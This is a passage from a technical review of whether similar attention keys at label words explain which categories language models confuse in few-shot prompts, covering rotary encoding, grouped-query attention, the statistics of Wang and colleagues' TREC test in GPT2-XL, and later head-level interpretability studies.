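The distances are the same in all three versions because they depend only on the attention-score gap, but this holds only if the measure keeps all directions. If M were 1, the original head would give distances of 4 and 0, because its queries vary most along the first axis. After the rescaling, they vary most along the second axis, and the distances would be 0 and 1. Adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the distances even with a small M, because the formula uses only the differences between keys. Wang and colleagues got similar results with different values of M, which suggests that the sensitivity to rescaling made little difference in their case.

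Morrow (2026) proves in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that the weights of any ordinary attention head have this freedom. Two models could produce identical outputs for every prompt and still differ in which label keys have a high cosine similarity.

Cosine might still be a rough guide to similar attention in a real model, because training doesn't choose P at random. Morrow shows that idealised training with infinitely small steps conserves a certain difference between the query weights and the key weights, so their relative scale depends on the initial weights. In small experiments, the common optimiser AdamW did not conserve this difference. The cosine between two label keys therefore depends partly on the initial weights and the optimiser. Somebody would have to compare it with the attention scores of the model in question to find out whether it is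 a useful guide.

### Rotary position encoding

GPT2-XL encodes position by adding a learned vector to each token's vector before the first layer, so the formulas above apply to its keys directly. Llama 3 uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the queries and keys inside every head.

The method divides a vector of d components into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position p, it rotates pair f by the angle p·ω_f, where ω_f = θ^(−2f/d) and θ is typically 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per token. In a key with 128 components, the last pair needs more than 50,000 tokens for one full turn. Because the same rule applies to queries, the dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are:

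q·k = Σ_f |q_f||k_f| cos(ω_f·s + φ_f)

Here s is the distance in tokens, |q_f| and |k_f| are the lengths of the two vectors within pair f, and φ_f is the angle between them before the rotation.

Researchers can compare label keys before or after the rotation. Attention uses the rotated vectors, so D equals the standard deviation of the attention-score gap only when it is computed from rotated keys. Comparing the keys before the rotation shows how similar they would be if both labels were at the same position.

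Comparing keys before or after the positional rotation can change their similarity considerably. Suppose two label words have identical keys before the rotation and stand three tokens apart. In the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, the rotation separates them by 3 radians, which makes them nearly opposite (a cosine of −0.99). In the slowest pair they remain practically identical. The cosine of the whole keys is an average over the pairs, weighted by squared length, so it depends on how much of the key lies in the fast pairs and on the distance between the labels in the prompt. A label set whose first label is one token longer can therefore give a different cosine even if the keys have the same content.

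Wertheimer and colleagues found that rotation lowers the cosines between keys in all three of their models, and lowers them more in longer texts. Consistent with this, a visualisation of Llama 3 8B keys in *AnTKV* (2025), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, shows clusters that are tighter and closer together before rotation than after it.

When computed with rotated vectors, the query-weighted distance also reflects the length of the text. A longer review puts the target position later, so its query is rotated by a larger angle. Two reviews with the same query before rotation could therefore have different attention-score gaps. This variation in attention is real, but it is unrelated to whether the reviews are favourable.

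Rotation also limits which changes to the keys leave attention the same. Adding one vector to every key after the rotation still has no effect, but adding it before the rotation changes attention, because the rotation then turns the vector by a different angle at each position and makes its contribution to the score depend on distance. Some heads rely on this dependence. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes heads that attend to the previous token using almost constant queries and keys. One of them scored 0.99 at this task, but only 0.08 without its fast pairs and 0.75 without its slow pairs, which lower the attention scores of all the keys. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) gives the same explanation for heads that attend at fixed distances. Different tokens have largely similar queries or keys in these heads, and the differences in attention come mainly from position.

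The shared part of the keys can therefore make a head in Llama 3 prefer the label at a particular distance from the end of the prompt. *TriAttention* indicates how strong such preferences are. Its formula predicted how attention scores vary with distance using only each head's mean query and mean key, and the average correlation with the actual scores was above 0.5 in each of three models. This preference between two labels is nearly constant across texts of equal length, so it isn't confusion.

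The matrix P is also more constrained, because it must have the same effect whether it comes before or after any of the rotations. Morrow shows that this leaves one rotation and one scaling for each pair of components, which reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128 for a head with 128 components. P's rotations don't affect the cosines between keys, but its 64 scalings can. P can stretch one axis and not the other, as in the example above, only if the two axes belong to different pairs. Cosine is therefore less arbitrary in Llama 3 than in GPT2-XL, but attention still doesn't determine it.

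This contrast doesn't cover GPT-J or Flan-T5. GPT-J rotates only part of each key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in designs of this type, the unrotated components match content regardless of position. Flan-T5 doesn't rotate its keys. Within its encoder and its decoder, it adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the tokens, so both kinds of invariance apply to it in full.

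### Keys with several queries, and keys with a few large components

In Llama 3 8B, each key head serves four query heads, a design called grouped-query attention that saves memory. A pair of label keys in one key head therefore has one cosine but four query-weighted distances, one per query head. These distances can rank pairs of keys in opposite orders. Suppose a second query head used the keys A, B and C from the example, but its queries had standard deviations of 0.1 and 2 instead of 2 and 0.1. For this head, A and B would be 0.2 apart and A and C would be 20 apart. It would distinguish mainly between A and C, while the first head would distinguish mainly between A and B.

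Sharing limits P further because all the query heads in a group must use the same matrix. A rescaling that made cosine similarity agree with the query-weighted distance for one head could make the two agree less for another.

A few components often contribute much more to the attention score than the rest. In models with rotary encoding, these components come in pairs, which *TriAttention* calls dominant frequency bands. The paper shows how tightly queries and keys cluster within these bands. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) links the rotation to a related imbalance, in which heads make poor use of some dimensions when retrieving information from far back in a text.

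A single large component shared by two keys can make their cosine similarity high. For example, suppose two keys have 128 components, where the first is 10 in both keys and each of the others is 0.5 or −0.5 at random. The first component contributes 100 to each key's squared length, and the other 127 together contribute about 32. The cosine will be around 0.76, although the other 127 components are unrelated. The first component has no effect on the attention-score gap because it is the same for both labels, so the query-weighted distance leaves it out.

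Large components can distort the query-weighted distance in a different way. If the queries vary a lot along one direction for reasons unrelated to the task, even a small difference between the label keys in that direction can account for most of D. This is because the weighting includes all variation in the queries, whether or not it is useful for classification.

### From one head to one number per pair

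So far, we have considered only one key per label, in one head. Comparing labels in a real model requires handling labels that span several tokens, across hundreds of heads.

For TREC, Wang and colleagues used only the first token of "Abbreviation", the one label that the model splits. This is reasonable when the labels' first tokens differ, but in a decoder-only model the first token's key can't contain information about the rest of the word. If a model split two labels after a shared first token such as "un", their first-token keys would be identical in the first layer, apart from position. The last token can attend to the whole word, but its key may mostly reflect a common ending. Averaging the keys of all the tokens is also inexact. The attention a two-token label receives is proportional to exp(q·k₁/√d) + exp(q·k₂/√d), and no single key reproduces this sum for every query, even up to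 a constant factor, unless k₁ and k₂ are the same.

GPT2-XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so every pair of labels has 1,200 distances, one per head. Wang and colleagues reported a single matrix of distances without specifying how they combined heads and layers. They probably joined the keys of several heads into longer vectors before they searched for directions, because they set M, the number of directions, to 100 and 200. A key in one head has 64 components, which allows at most 64 directions at right angles to each other.

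Joining the heads' vectors changes what the distance measures. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the heads' dot products, so with all directions included, D becomes the standard deviation of the summed gap. Gaps that vary in opposite ways then cancel, as attention weights can when they are summed over heads. If one head has gaps of 3 and −3 for two texts and another has −3 and 3, each head has a distance of 3, but the joined distance is 0.

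Averaging the distances computed for each head avoids the cancellation, but it gives heads that have no influence on the answer as much weight as those that do. In the swapping experiment by Sun and colleagues, performance depended heavily on a small share of the heads, so an average over all heads may mostly describe irrelevant ones. An average of cosines has the same problem.

A head can also give one label much more weight than another while paying little attention to either. Wertheimer and colleagues explain why many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the prompt, which carries little meaning. Queries and keys tend to point away from each other, so most dot products are negative. The first token's key is very short, so its dot product is close to zero, which makes it the highest score by default. In such a head, two labels might get weights of 0.0074 and 0.001. The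 ratio is the same 7.4 to 1 as in the toy head, but hardly any of either label's value vector reaches the target position. Neither cosine similarity nor the query-weighted distance reflects how little attention the labels get.

A researcher can avoid several of these choices by recording the attention-score gap in each head for every text, after any rotation, and taking its standard deviation. This gives D with all directions included and requires no principal component analysis. It also works for Flan-T5, which has no fixed difference between label keys because the keys can change from one text to the next. Splitting the recorded gaps by true category then separates the variation that helps classification from the variation that doesn't.

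## The few-shot test: question types in GPT2-XL

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation on one model, GPT2-XL, and one dataset, TREC. They computed the query-weighted distance between each pair of label keys and compared it with how much the model confused the corresponding categories. They chose this combination because GPT2-XL confuses some TREC categories a lot and others very little. This was sensible, because the test needs differences in confusion for the distances to predict. But the result may not carry over to datasets where confusion is more even.

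### The questions and the prompt

The TREC test set has 500 questions in six categories of very different sizes, and Wang and colleagues used all of them.

| Label | Example question | Number of test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | What does NASA stand for? | 9 |
| Entity | What is the fastest fish in the world? | 94 |
| Description | What is an atom? | 138 |
| Person | Who discovered penicillin? | 65 |
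| Location | Where is Lake Titicaca? | 81 |
| Number | How many bones does a dog have? | 113 |

Each prompt gave one demonstration per category, in the form "Question: … Answer Type: …", and then the question to classify. GPT2-XL classified 57.6% of TREC questions correctly. Always answering "Description" would get 27.6% on the full test set. Five demonstrations per category raised accuracy only to 60.4%.

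Another of their experiments suggests that many of the errors on TREC are real confusion. Anchor re-weighting, which rescales the attention to each label word, is well suited to correcting a constant preference for one label. Trained on four extra examples per category, it raised GPT2-XL's accuracy from 61.3% to 90.1% on the film reviews and from 15.4% to 41.6% on EmoContext, but only from 57.6% to 60.9% on TREC. If a constant preference caused most of the TREC errors, accuracy there should have risen more. However, 24 examples may also have been too few for a task with six labels.

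### How they scored the actual confusion

For each pair of categories, Wang and colleagues computed the AUC from the model's rescaled probabilities for the two labels. For Entity and Description, which together have 232 questions, the score excludes the other four labels. If the model gives a question probabilities of 0.3 for "Entity", 0.2 for "Description" and 0.4 for "Number", it answers "Number", but the score uses only the first two probabilities, rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4.

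Wang and colleagues chose not to measure confusion by counting wrong answers because earlier research had found that the probabilities of few-shot prompted models are poorly calibrated. These probabilities shift with the order of the demonstrations and with the model's bias toward particular label words, so a count would include errors caused by these effects as well as by label confusion.

Counting confusions makes more sense when the aim is to correct a system's errors, whatever their cause. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) describes a classifier that first retrieves a shortlist of candidate labels. The method counts how often the system mistakes each label for each of the others on the training data, and uses the counts to find every label's "confusion partner". Whenever a label is on the shortlist, its partner is added too.

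On TREC, a simple count of errors would hide most of the confusion that involves Abbreviation. The nine abbreviation questions can produce at most nine errors, while a slight tendency to misread the 138 description questions could easily produce more. AUC avoids this problem by comparing every question in one category with every question in the other. However, it can't show whether the model answers "Entity" to description questions or "Description" to entity questions.

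### The published result

Wang and colleagues present two heatmaps, one of the confusion predicted between pairs of labels (the distances) and one of the confusion measured (the AUCs). They call both quantities confusion scores, although a lower number means more confusion.

The distance correctly identified Description and Entity as the pair that GPT2-XL confused most. It also did "reasonably well", in the paper's words, on Entity–Abbreviation and Description–Abbreviation, which the model confused quite often.

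They describe the match as a high correlation but give no coefficient. In the caption, they say only that the heatmaps are similar for the confusing pairs, so the heatmaps may agree much less on the order of the other twelve pairs.

Heatmaps are also a poor way to judge a correlation. Each has 36 cells, but Wang and colleagues set both scores to 1 in the six diagonal cells, and the other 30 show each of the 15 pairs twice. The scales also differ. A distance of 0.5 means two keys are half as far apart as the most distant pair, whereas an AUC of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance. Only the order of the pairs is comparable, so a rank correlation over the 15 pairs would have been more informative.

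The result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of M, the number of query directions, because the predicted matrix looked much the same for all six values. But all six versions use the same model, prompts and questions, so they aren't independent confirmations. They would also agree if a few directions accounted for most of the variation in the queries.

### How much 15 pairs can show

The 15 distances come from only six labels. Each label belongs to five pairs, so one unusual key can change five distances. The distances also constrain each other. If Entity is close to both Description and Abbreviation, then Description and Abbreviation can't be far apart.

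This matters here because the three pairs that Wang and colleagues name are all the pairs among three labels. In the best case for their explanation, these pairs have both the three smallest distances and the three lowest AUCs. There are 455 ways to choose three pairs out of 15, so the chance of such a match would be 1 in 455 if the pairs were independent.

A fairer calculation is to shuffle the six label names in one matrix and leave the other unchanged, which keeps the dependence between pairs. The three closest pairs then still link three labels, and there are 20 ways to choose three labels out of six, so the chance of a match is 1 in 20. If the most confused pair also has to be the closest, the chance is 1 in 60. This is reasonably good evidence that the match isn't an accident, but it is much weaker than treating the 15 pairs as independent would suggest, and the calculation assumes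 a closer match than Wang and colleagues describe.

The same shuffling gives a significance test, called a Mantel test. It computes the correlation for all 720 ways to assign the six names, and the p-value is the share of assignments whose correlation is at least as high as the real one. The p-value can be as low as 1/720, or about 0.001, so even six labels could have given a convincing result. Wang and colleagues did not report this test.

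The result is more fragile because two of the three named pairs include Abbreviation, which has only nine questions. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUC by 1/9, or 0.11. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03 for Description–Entity, but between 0.07 and 0.10 for Entity–Abbreviation.

The key for "Abbreviation" is also unusual, because it comes only from the word's first token, while the other five keys belong to whole words. That token comes after its demonstration and can still carry information from it. It is hard to tell whether using a fragment moves the key closer to the others or further away. Without Abbreviation, ten pairs remain, and the only named result left is that the closest pair is the most confused one, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

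The choice of demonstrations may also matter, because with one per category, each label key reflects a single question from its category and whatever came earlier in the prompt. Adjacent label words might also have similar keys simply because of GPT2-XL's position vectors. Wang and colleagues used five random seeds but did not report how much the two matrices varied between them. If the same pairs stayed close in every draw of demonstrations, the distances would more likely reflect the categories than one particular prompt.

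Even a perfect match would not show whether similar keys cause confusion or only accompany it. Questions about abbreviations, entities and descriptions often begin with "What", while those in the other three categories often begin with "Who", "Where" or "How many". These shared opening words alone could explain both the confusion and the similar keys. The label words may also overlap in meaning.

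### Which heads and layers

Wang and colleagues do not make clear how they combined GPT2-XL's heads. They write that they extracted the components of the keys along the main query directions and concatenated all heads, which suggests that they found the directions separately in each head. But their larger values of M would have required joining the heads before finding the directions.

The order affects the result. If the gap is 3 in one head and −3 in the other, joining the heads first gives a distance of 0. Joining them afterwards adds the squared distances and gives √(9 + 9), or about 4.2.

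The paper also doesn't specify the layers or exactly how the heads are treated. Anyone who wants to repeat the test could check the public code repository listed by LancoPKU, the Peking University group behind the paper.

These details could change the result because heads contribute very different things. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) splits the output of language models into the contributions of individual attention heads and feed-forward networks. Some of these components classified well on their own even when the full model did badly, others did much worse than chance, and some always predicted the same label.

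A distance that includes every head mixes all of these. Chang and colleagues also found that a component's accuracy was fairly consistent across sets of demonstrations. A researcher could therefore use one set to find the heads that classify well, then measure key distances in those heads with another set. If the explanation is right, the distances in these heads should predict confusion better than those in all heads combined.

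### The lack of a larger test

No one appears to have published a replication of this comparison on another dataset or in a newer few-shot model. GPT-J would have been an easy second case, since Wang and colleagues had already run it on TREC for their other experiments. Their other datasets would have helped less because they have fewer labels. Four labels give only six pairs and 24 ways to assign the names, so the lowest possible p-value in a Mantel test is about 0.04. The film review dataset has only one pair.

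Later research has examined parts of the mechanism without repeating the test. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) studied few-shot prompts with the labels "foo" and "bar". When the model's prediction shifted from "foo" to "bar", certain heads attended less to the "foo" positions and more to the "bar" positions. This fits the idea that the match between queries and label keys helps determine the answer. But with only two labels, the study can't show whether labels with more similar keys are confused more often.

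*DirectProbe* (2021) gives an idea of what a larger test might look like, though it examined BERT, a different kind of model that researchers usually combine with a trained classifier instead of a prompt. For five language tasks, it measured the distances between the clusters that texts with different labels form in BERT's last layer. It then sorted the label pairs into three groups by distance and counted the best classifier's errors in each group. The group with the smallest distances contained 42% to 86% of the label pairs, depending on the task, but 93% to nearly 100% of the errors.

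The clusters consist of the items to classify, not label words, so this isn't evidence about label keys. In an attention head, the nearest equivalent would be the distance between the queries for two categories. But the study covered 45 to 1,081 label pairs per task and reported the errors as numbers, so readers can judge how strong the relationship is.

TREC would allow something similar for label keys, since its questions are also sorted into 50 finer categories, which give 1,225 pairs. The six demonstrations that Wang and colleagues used came to about 61 tokens, so 50 demonstrations would need roughly 500, which fits within GPT2-XL's limit of 1,024. The 500 test questions would be too few for so many categories, so a researcher would have to add questions from the training set. GPT2-XL may well be too weak to handle 50 labels at once, so a newer model would be a better choice.

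## What keys at label positions do in few-shot prompts

Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on the claim that, in individual attention heads, the match between the query at the target position and the keys at the label words helps select the answer. Their evidence came from attention summed over whole layers, but later studies looked at individual heads, and some separated the effect of the keys from that of the values. These studies mostly support the claim, but they also suggest that a label's key depends more on its demonstrations than on the label word.

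### Heads that promote one label

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, used the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn which label stood for which category only from the demonstrations. They tested Llama-7B and GPT-J with two demonstrations per label in each prompt, on five datasets covering financial news, news topics, Amazon reviews, hate speech and film reviews.

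Yu and Ananiadou looked for the important heads by disabling the heads in the deep layers one at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. They also calculated how much each head's output raised the log probability of the predicted label. In each model, 12 heads ranked highly on both measures, and they called these "in-context heads". Six supported "foo" and six supported "bar".

Average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 24.4% in runs that each disabled only the six in-context heads for the correct label, but the full results are rather different.

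| Model | Correct label | All heads active | "Foo" heads disabled | "Bar" heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | foo | 86.0% | 0.01% | 99.3% |
| Llama-7B | bar | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | foo | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J | bar | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

Without its "foo" heads, Llama-7B answered "bar" almost every time. A model that had lost only the ability to match texts with demonstrations would guess and be right about half the time, so disabling the heads mainly gave the model a constant preference for the other label. The heads have a large effect on how probable each label is, but these accuracies can't show how much the heads help the model tell the two categories apart. An AUC would have been more informative.

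The attention weights are better evidence. Yu and Ananiadou swapped the labels in each prompt but left the sentences in place, which changed the correct answer from "foo" to "bar". In Llama-7B's "foo" heads, attention to the "foo" positions fell by 22% and attention to the "bar" positions rose by 125%. In the "bar" heads, the corresponding changes were −44% and +91%. GPT-J's heads changed in the same directions. The values showed no such consistent pattern, so Yu and Ananiadou concluded that the shift in attention was the main cause of the new answer.

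Before the exchange, Llama-7B's "foo" heads gave the "foo" positions a total weight of 0.74 and the "bar" positions 0.05. If the percentages apply to these averages, the same heads still gave "foo" more than five times as much attention as "bar" when the answer was "bar". Most of the gap in their attention scores is therefore a constant preference for "foo", and the rest depends on the match. The "bar" heads went from giving "foo" about 1.9 times as much attention as "bar" to giving "bar" about 1.8 times as much as "foo".

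The order of the demonstrations is a serious confound. In every standard prompt, the two demonstrations from the same category as the final text came last, so a model that always repeated the most recent label would have scored 100%. Exchanging the labels also moved "foo" from the late positions to the early ones, so the shift in attention could reflect position as well as content.

Position mattered a lot. When Yu and Ananiadou compared the original order with three others, accuracy had an average standard deviation of 31 percentage points in Llama-7B and 38 in GPT-J. Removing the effect of position inside the in-context heads reduced this variation by only 23% and 11%, respectively. They suggest the rest arises in earlier layers, where position also affects what the model collects at each token.

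### The label in the values and the category in the keys

Yu and Ananiadou propose that, within in-context heads, the value at a label position carries the identity of the label, while the key carries the content of its demonstration. In their account, the query carries the content of the text to classify, so the head attends to labels whose demonstrations resemble that text and copies those labels to the target position.

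The idea came from a small case in GPT2-large. The prompt was "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:", and the model correctly answered "foo". Yu and Ananiadou multiplied the vectors of one attention head by the matrix the model uses to predict its output, which gave a ranked list of words for each vector. The table gives some of the highest-ranked words.

| Label position | Words from the value | Words from the key |
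|---|---|---|
| "bar" after "love" | BAR, Barron, Barrett | kisses, goddess, love |
| "bar" after "like" | BAR, Barron, Barrett | style, oriented, like |
| "foo" after "eight" | foo, Foo, FO | foo, mc, blah |
| "foo" after "two" | foo, Foo, fo | foo, infinity, three |

The values fit the proposal well, but the keys fit it less well, since "foo" is the top word for both "foo" keys and the key after "eight" has no number words near the top. These keys seem to contain some information about the label as well as the demonstration. In a second example, which uses news articles, the key after a business story gives "Bloomberg" and "Investor". The query gives a fragment of "Liverpool", the subject of the article to classify, but most of its other words are unrelated, such as "Pipe" and "Flavoring".

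Word lists like these are suggestive at best. Gao and Gao tested the separate roles of keys and values by intervening in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They prepared pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect, and patched the keys or values at the label words from one prompt into the other. They then measured the change in the margin, which is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. The margin is measured in nats, and a margin of 1 nat means that the correct label is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

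The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The last two columns give the effect of patching only the keys or only the values in the eight heads that distinguished most sharply between matching and non-matching labels.

| Change to the prompt | Effect of the whole change | Keys of eight heads | Values of eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one demonstration's sentence with one from the other category | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

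The values thus carry the label's identity to the answer, and the keys carry the category of the preceding sentence. This is good evidence for the proposal, although the keys of the eight heads account for only about a fifth of the new sentence's effect. Patching the label words' keys and values together in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 nats.

Gao and Gao also replaced a sentence with another from the same category. The average margin changed by only 0.08 nats, and no patch from this prompt changed it by more than 0.06. For a given task, the signal that the model writes into the label words lies along a single direction shared by both labels. The part of the key that matters here apparently encodes the demonstration's category but not its exact wording or the label word after it.

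Zheng and colleagues found something similar with their rule about string length. They erased information about length from the vectors at LLaMA-7B's answer positions. This greatly reduced accuracy in the early layers but hardly mattered in the middle layers, presumably because the model had by then turned the length into something more abstract, such as whether the string was long or short.

### What this implies for label confusion

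These findings make it more plausible that two labels in a few-shot prompt have similar keys because the model represents their demonstrations similarly, rather than because the label words are alike. For example, "Entity" and "Description" aren't close synonyms, but they might have similar keys because the prompt's examples for them were "What is the fastest fish in the world?" and "What is an atom?"

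Changing the examples should then change which labels the model confuses. An entity question that looks less like a request for a description, such as "Which fish swims fastest?", might make the two keys less similar and reduce the confusion. But swapping the label words between categories should have little effect on which categories the model confuses, at least when the labels are arbitrary.

The result for sentences from the same category limits the first prediction. A new example should matter only if it changes how the model represents the category, and on average it didn't in Gao and Gao's prompts. But they used pairs of quite distinct categories, such as animals and food, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. For example, reordering the demonstrations also left the average margin unchanged, but moved the margin by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts.

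Neither experiment tests the prediction directly. A task with two labels has only one pair to confuse, so it can't show that the most confused pair changes with the examples.

### Encoding, merging and retrieving

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* describes a similar process in three steps for ordinary classification tasks. Cho and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Falcon on six datasets, including TREC, usually with four demonstrations per prompt.

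In the encoding step, the vector at the colon before each label comes to represent the preceding text. Cho and colleagues averaged these vectors by category for 256 texts and assigned new texts to the category with the nearest average. This classifier was quite accurate.

In the merging step, attention heads copy the encoded text from the colon to the label word, even if the label is wrong. When Cho and colleagues replaced "positive" with "negative" after a favourable review, about the same number of heads copied the text.

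The label's own meaning still affected the vector at the label word. A classifier trained on vectors at the colons could partly recognise a text's category from this vector. It was more accurate there than at the colon when the label was correct, and less accurate when the label was wrong. For labels with familiar meanings, the category of the demonstration and the meaning of the word seem to overlap in the same vector, so keys computed from it may reflect both.

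In the retrieval step, heads at the final colon attend to label words whose merged content resembles the new text, and copy those labels. Only some heads can do this well. Cho and colleagues applied the combined query and key matrices of individual heads to the vectors at the label words in a film-review prompt. The best head separated the "positive" positions from the "negative" ones, while the worst head in the same layer mixed them. The distance between the same two labels can therefore vary from head to head.

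To test whether the model needs each step, they blocked four kinds of attention connection in every layer of Llama 3 8B, including the one from label words to the final colon.

| Blocked connection | Change in accuracy (points) | Change after blocking as many random connections (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration texts to their colons | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Text to classify to the final colon | −28.4 | −0.6 |
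| Demonstration colons to label words | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Label words to the final colon | −10.2 | −0.1 |

For comparison, removing all the demonstrations lowered performance by 17.9 points. Blocking the merging step had a surprisingly small effect. If the label words got all their information about the texts from the colons, blocking this step should have done about as much damage as stopping the final colon from attending to the label words. The label words may also collect information directly from the sentences, as Gao and Gao found in their models. Or perhaps the model doesn't need much demonstration content at a word like "positive", because it already encodes the word's meaning.

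Cho and colleagues describe several routes that bypass the three steps. The encoding at the final colon can influence the output directly, which would give the model some ability to classify without any demonstrations. The final colon can also attend to the earlier colons, where the model has already predicted the labels of the demonstrations. Blocking this shortcut reduced performance by 1.6 points. Since heads in the same layer can carry out different steps, several versions of the process may run in parallel.

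In Llama 3 70B, they found that the simple classifier reached 84.3% accuracy using the final colon's vector at layer 34 of 80, while the full model's answers were right only 66.2% of the time. The colon's vector already separated the categories fairly well, so many of the errors must arise later, when the model turns this information into a label. Poor matching with the label keys could cause these errors, but so could a constant preference for one label. The comparison also somewhat favours the classifier, which had 256 labelled texts, while the prompt had four.

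### Many weak comparisons

Gao and Gao give the most detailed account of the matching. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads in the upper layers, which they call readers, attend more to a label word when its demonstration has the same category as the new text. The difference within a single reader is usually small. A match raises the attention score by 0.2 to 0.4 nats, which multiplies the attention weight by about 1.2 to 1.5, while scores for individual label positions vary by about 0.5 nats for other reasons.

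Disabling the most important reader lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats, but disabling twenty together lowered it by 0.74 nats, roughly the whole margin. Disabling twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02 nats. In a separate test, Gao and Gao patched in the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt that differed in the category of one sentence. This reproduced 60% of the full effect of that change in Qwen3-4B, about 45% in Llama-3.2-3B and all of it in SmolLM3-3B.

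These results support the claim that query-key matching at label positions helps to select the answer. They also make the distance between two keys in any one head less informative. If dozens of heads each contribute a small difference, and these differences tend to point the same way, the model can tell two labels apart even if their keys are close in most of these heads. The readers are also not interchangeable. When Gao and Gao disabled seventeen of the twenty and amplified the other three, they restored only part of the margin, so the disabled heads evidently provide information that these three lack.

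The queries get their category information from a separate source. In Qwen3-4B, two heads write about 40% of the information about the new text's category that affects the answer. The direction they write at the target position has a cosine of only 0.07 with the category direction at the label words. The two directions match only after each head that reads them multiplies the first by its query matrix and the second by its key matrix. So the model can match a text with a demonstration even if it represents their shared category differently in the two places. Comparing word lists for queries and keys, as Yu and Ananiadou did, could easily miss such a match.

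These models never learned some rules, such as whether a word has an even number of letters, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. For such prompts, Gao and Gao manually added a category signal to the matching label words and to the target position, which raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. Adding the signal only to the label words, or only to the target position, had almost no effect. This supports the earlier point that distinct label keys don't help unless the queries also distinguish the categories.

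### Other reasons to attend to a label

Attention to a demonstration doesn't depend only on how well it matches the new text. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind the anchor hypothesis, studies tasks such as turning present-tense verbs into the past tense. Its prompts mix clear examples with ambiguous ones that fit more than one rule. For instance, "put" has the same form in both tenses, so it could also be an example of copying.

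The heads that carry information about the task attended more to the clear examples than to the ambiguous ones. To test whether the keys caused this preference, the researchers replaced the keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from clear examples in other prompts. The preference disappeared, as it did when they gave the clear examples ambiguous keys. The query stayed the same in both cases, so these swaps are direct evidence that keys affect which examples a head attends to.

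The preference was much stronger when the examples could attend to one another. In one ten-example task, the three clear examples received 61% of the attention to examples, compared with 32% when each example was processed in isolation. An example's key therefore depends on the examples before it, so a demonstration with one label could make the keys of two other labels more or less similar.

In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples changed which ones the heads attended to most, while replacing the new input mainly changed the total attention the examples received. Tasks about capital letters were an exception. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* thus qualifies the idea that heads simply attend to the demonstration most similar to the new text. But the examples in a word-mapping task all follow one rule, so they support the same kind of answer. Similarity to the new text is probably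 more important in classification, where the model has to choose between labels.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, raise a more serious objection. They found that some attention heads in Llama 3 8B and five other models mainly raise the probability of the whole label set, while others raise the probability of the correct label relative to the other labels. On seven classification datasets, again including TREC, the first group attended much more to the label words, while the second attended mostly to the text being classified.

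With the top 3% of heads for the label set disabled, Llama 3 8B gave an answer from the label set only about 20% of the time, compared with nearly 100% before. With the top 3% for the correct label disabled instead, it still usually gave one of the labels, but its accuracy fell by about 30%. Much of the attention to label words may therefore serve only to establish which answers are possible. This would also fit the finding in *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) that accuracy collapses when all the demonstrations have the same label.

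This doesn't rule out selection by key matching. Yang and colleagues scored heads for the correct label by the direction of their output relative to its size, so a head with a very small output in exactly the right direction could outrank one with a large output in roughly the right direction. Heads that copy a matching label also raise the probability of the label set, and could easily end up in that group. When such heads are disabled, the model mostly answers with words outside the label set, so the test can't show whether they also helped to choose between labels.

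The heads that attend to the new text may also depend on the label words indirectly. They still mattered when Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", whose meanings can't be inferred from the new text alone. But the tokens of the new text come after the demonstrations, so their representations could already contain that information. If so, some of the matching with label keys may happen before the target position, which the measure of Wang and colleagues doesn't cover.

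### Differences from the anchor hypothesis

Yu and Ananiadou, Cho and colleagues, and Gao and Gao agree with Wang and colleagues that label words collect information from the demonstrations and that later heads read it there. They differ on where the information about a text is clearest. Cho and colleagues found that the colon before a label represents the text better than the label word does. On this view, the label word serves more to combine the demonstration's content with the label that the model has to copy.

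Separating keys from values also shows that attention is not always a good stand-in for a label's probability. In Llama-7B's "foo" heads it is a reasonable one, as Wang and colleagues assumed, because the values at the two kinds of label position promoted their own labels about equally strongly (0.61 and 0.57 in log probability). In GPT-J's "foo" heads, the value at a "foo" position favoured "foo" by 0.96, but the value at a "bar" position also favoured "foo", by 0.10. Moving attention from "foo" to "bar" in these heads therefore weakens the support for "foo" without adding any for "bar".

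Label repetition poses a problem for the TREC test. Gao and Gao found that Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per category, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. A signal at the target position indicates whether any label has occurred more than once. Without this signal, the readers direct most of their attention to the first token of the prompt. One of the sharpest readers gave that token 91% of its attention when no label was repeated.

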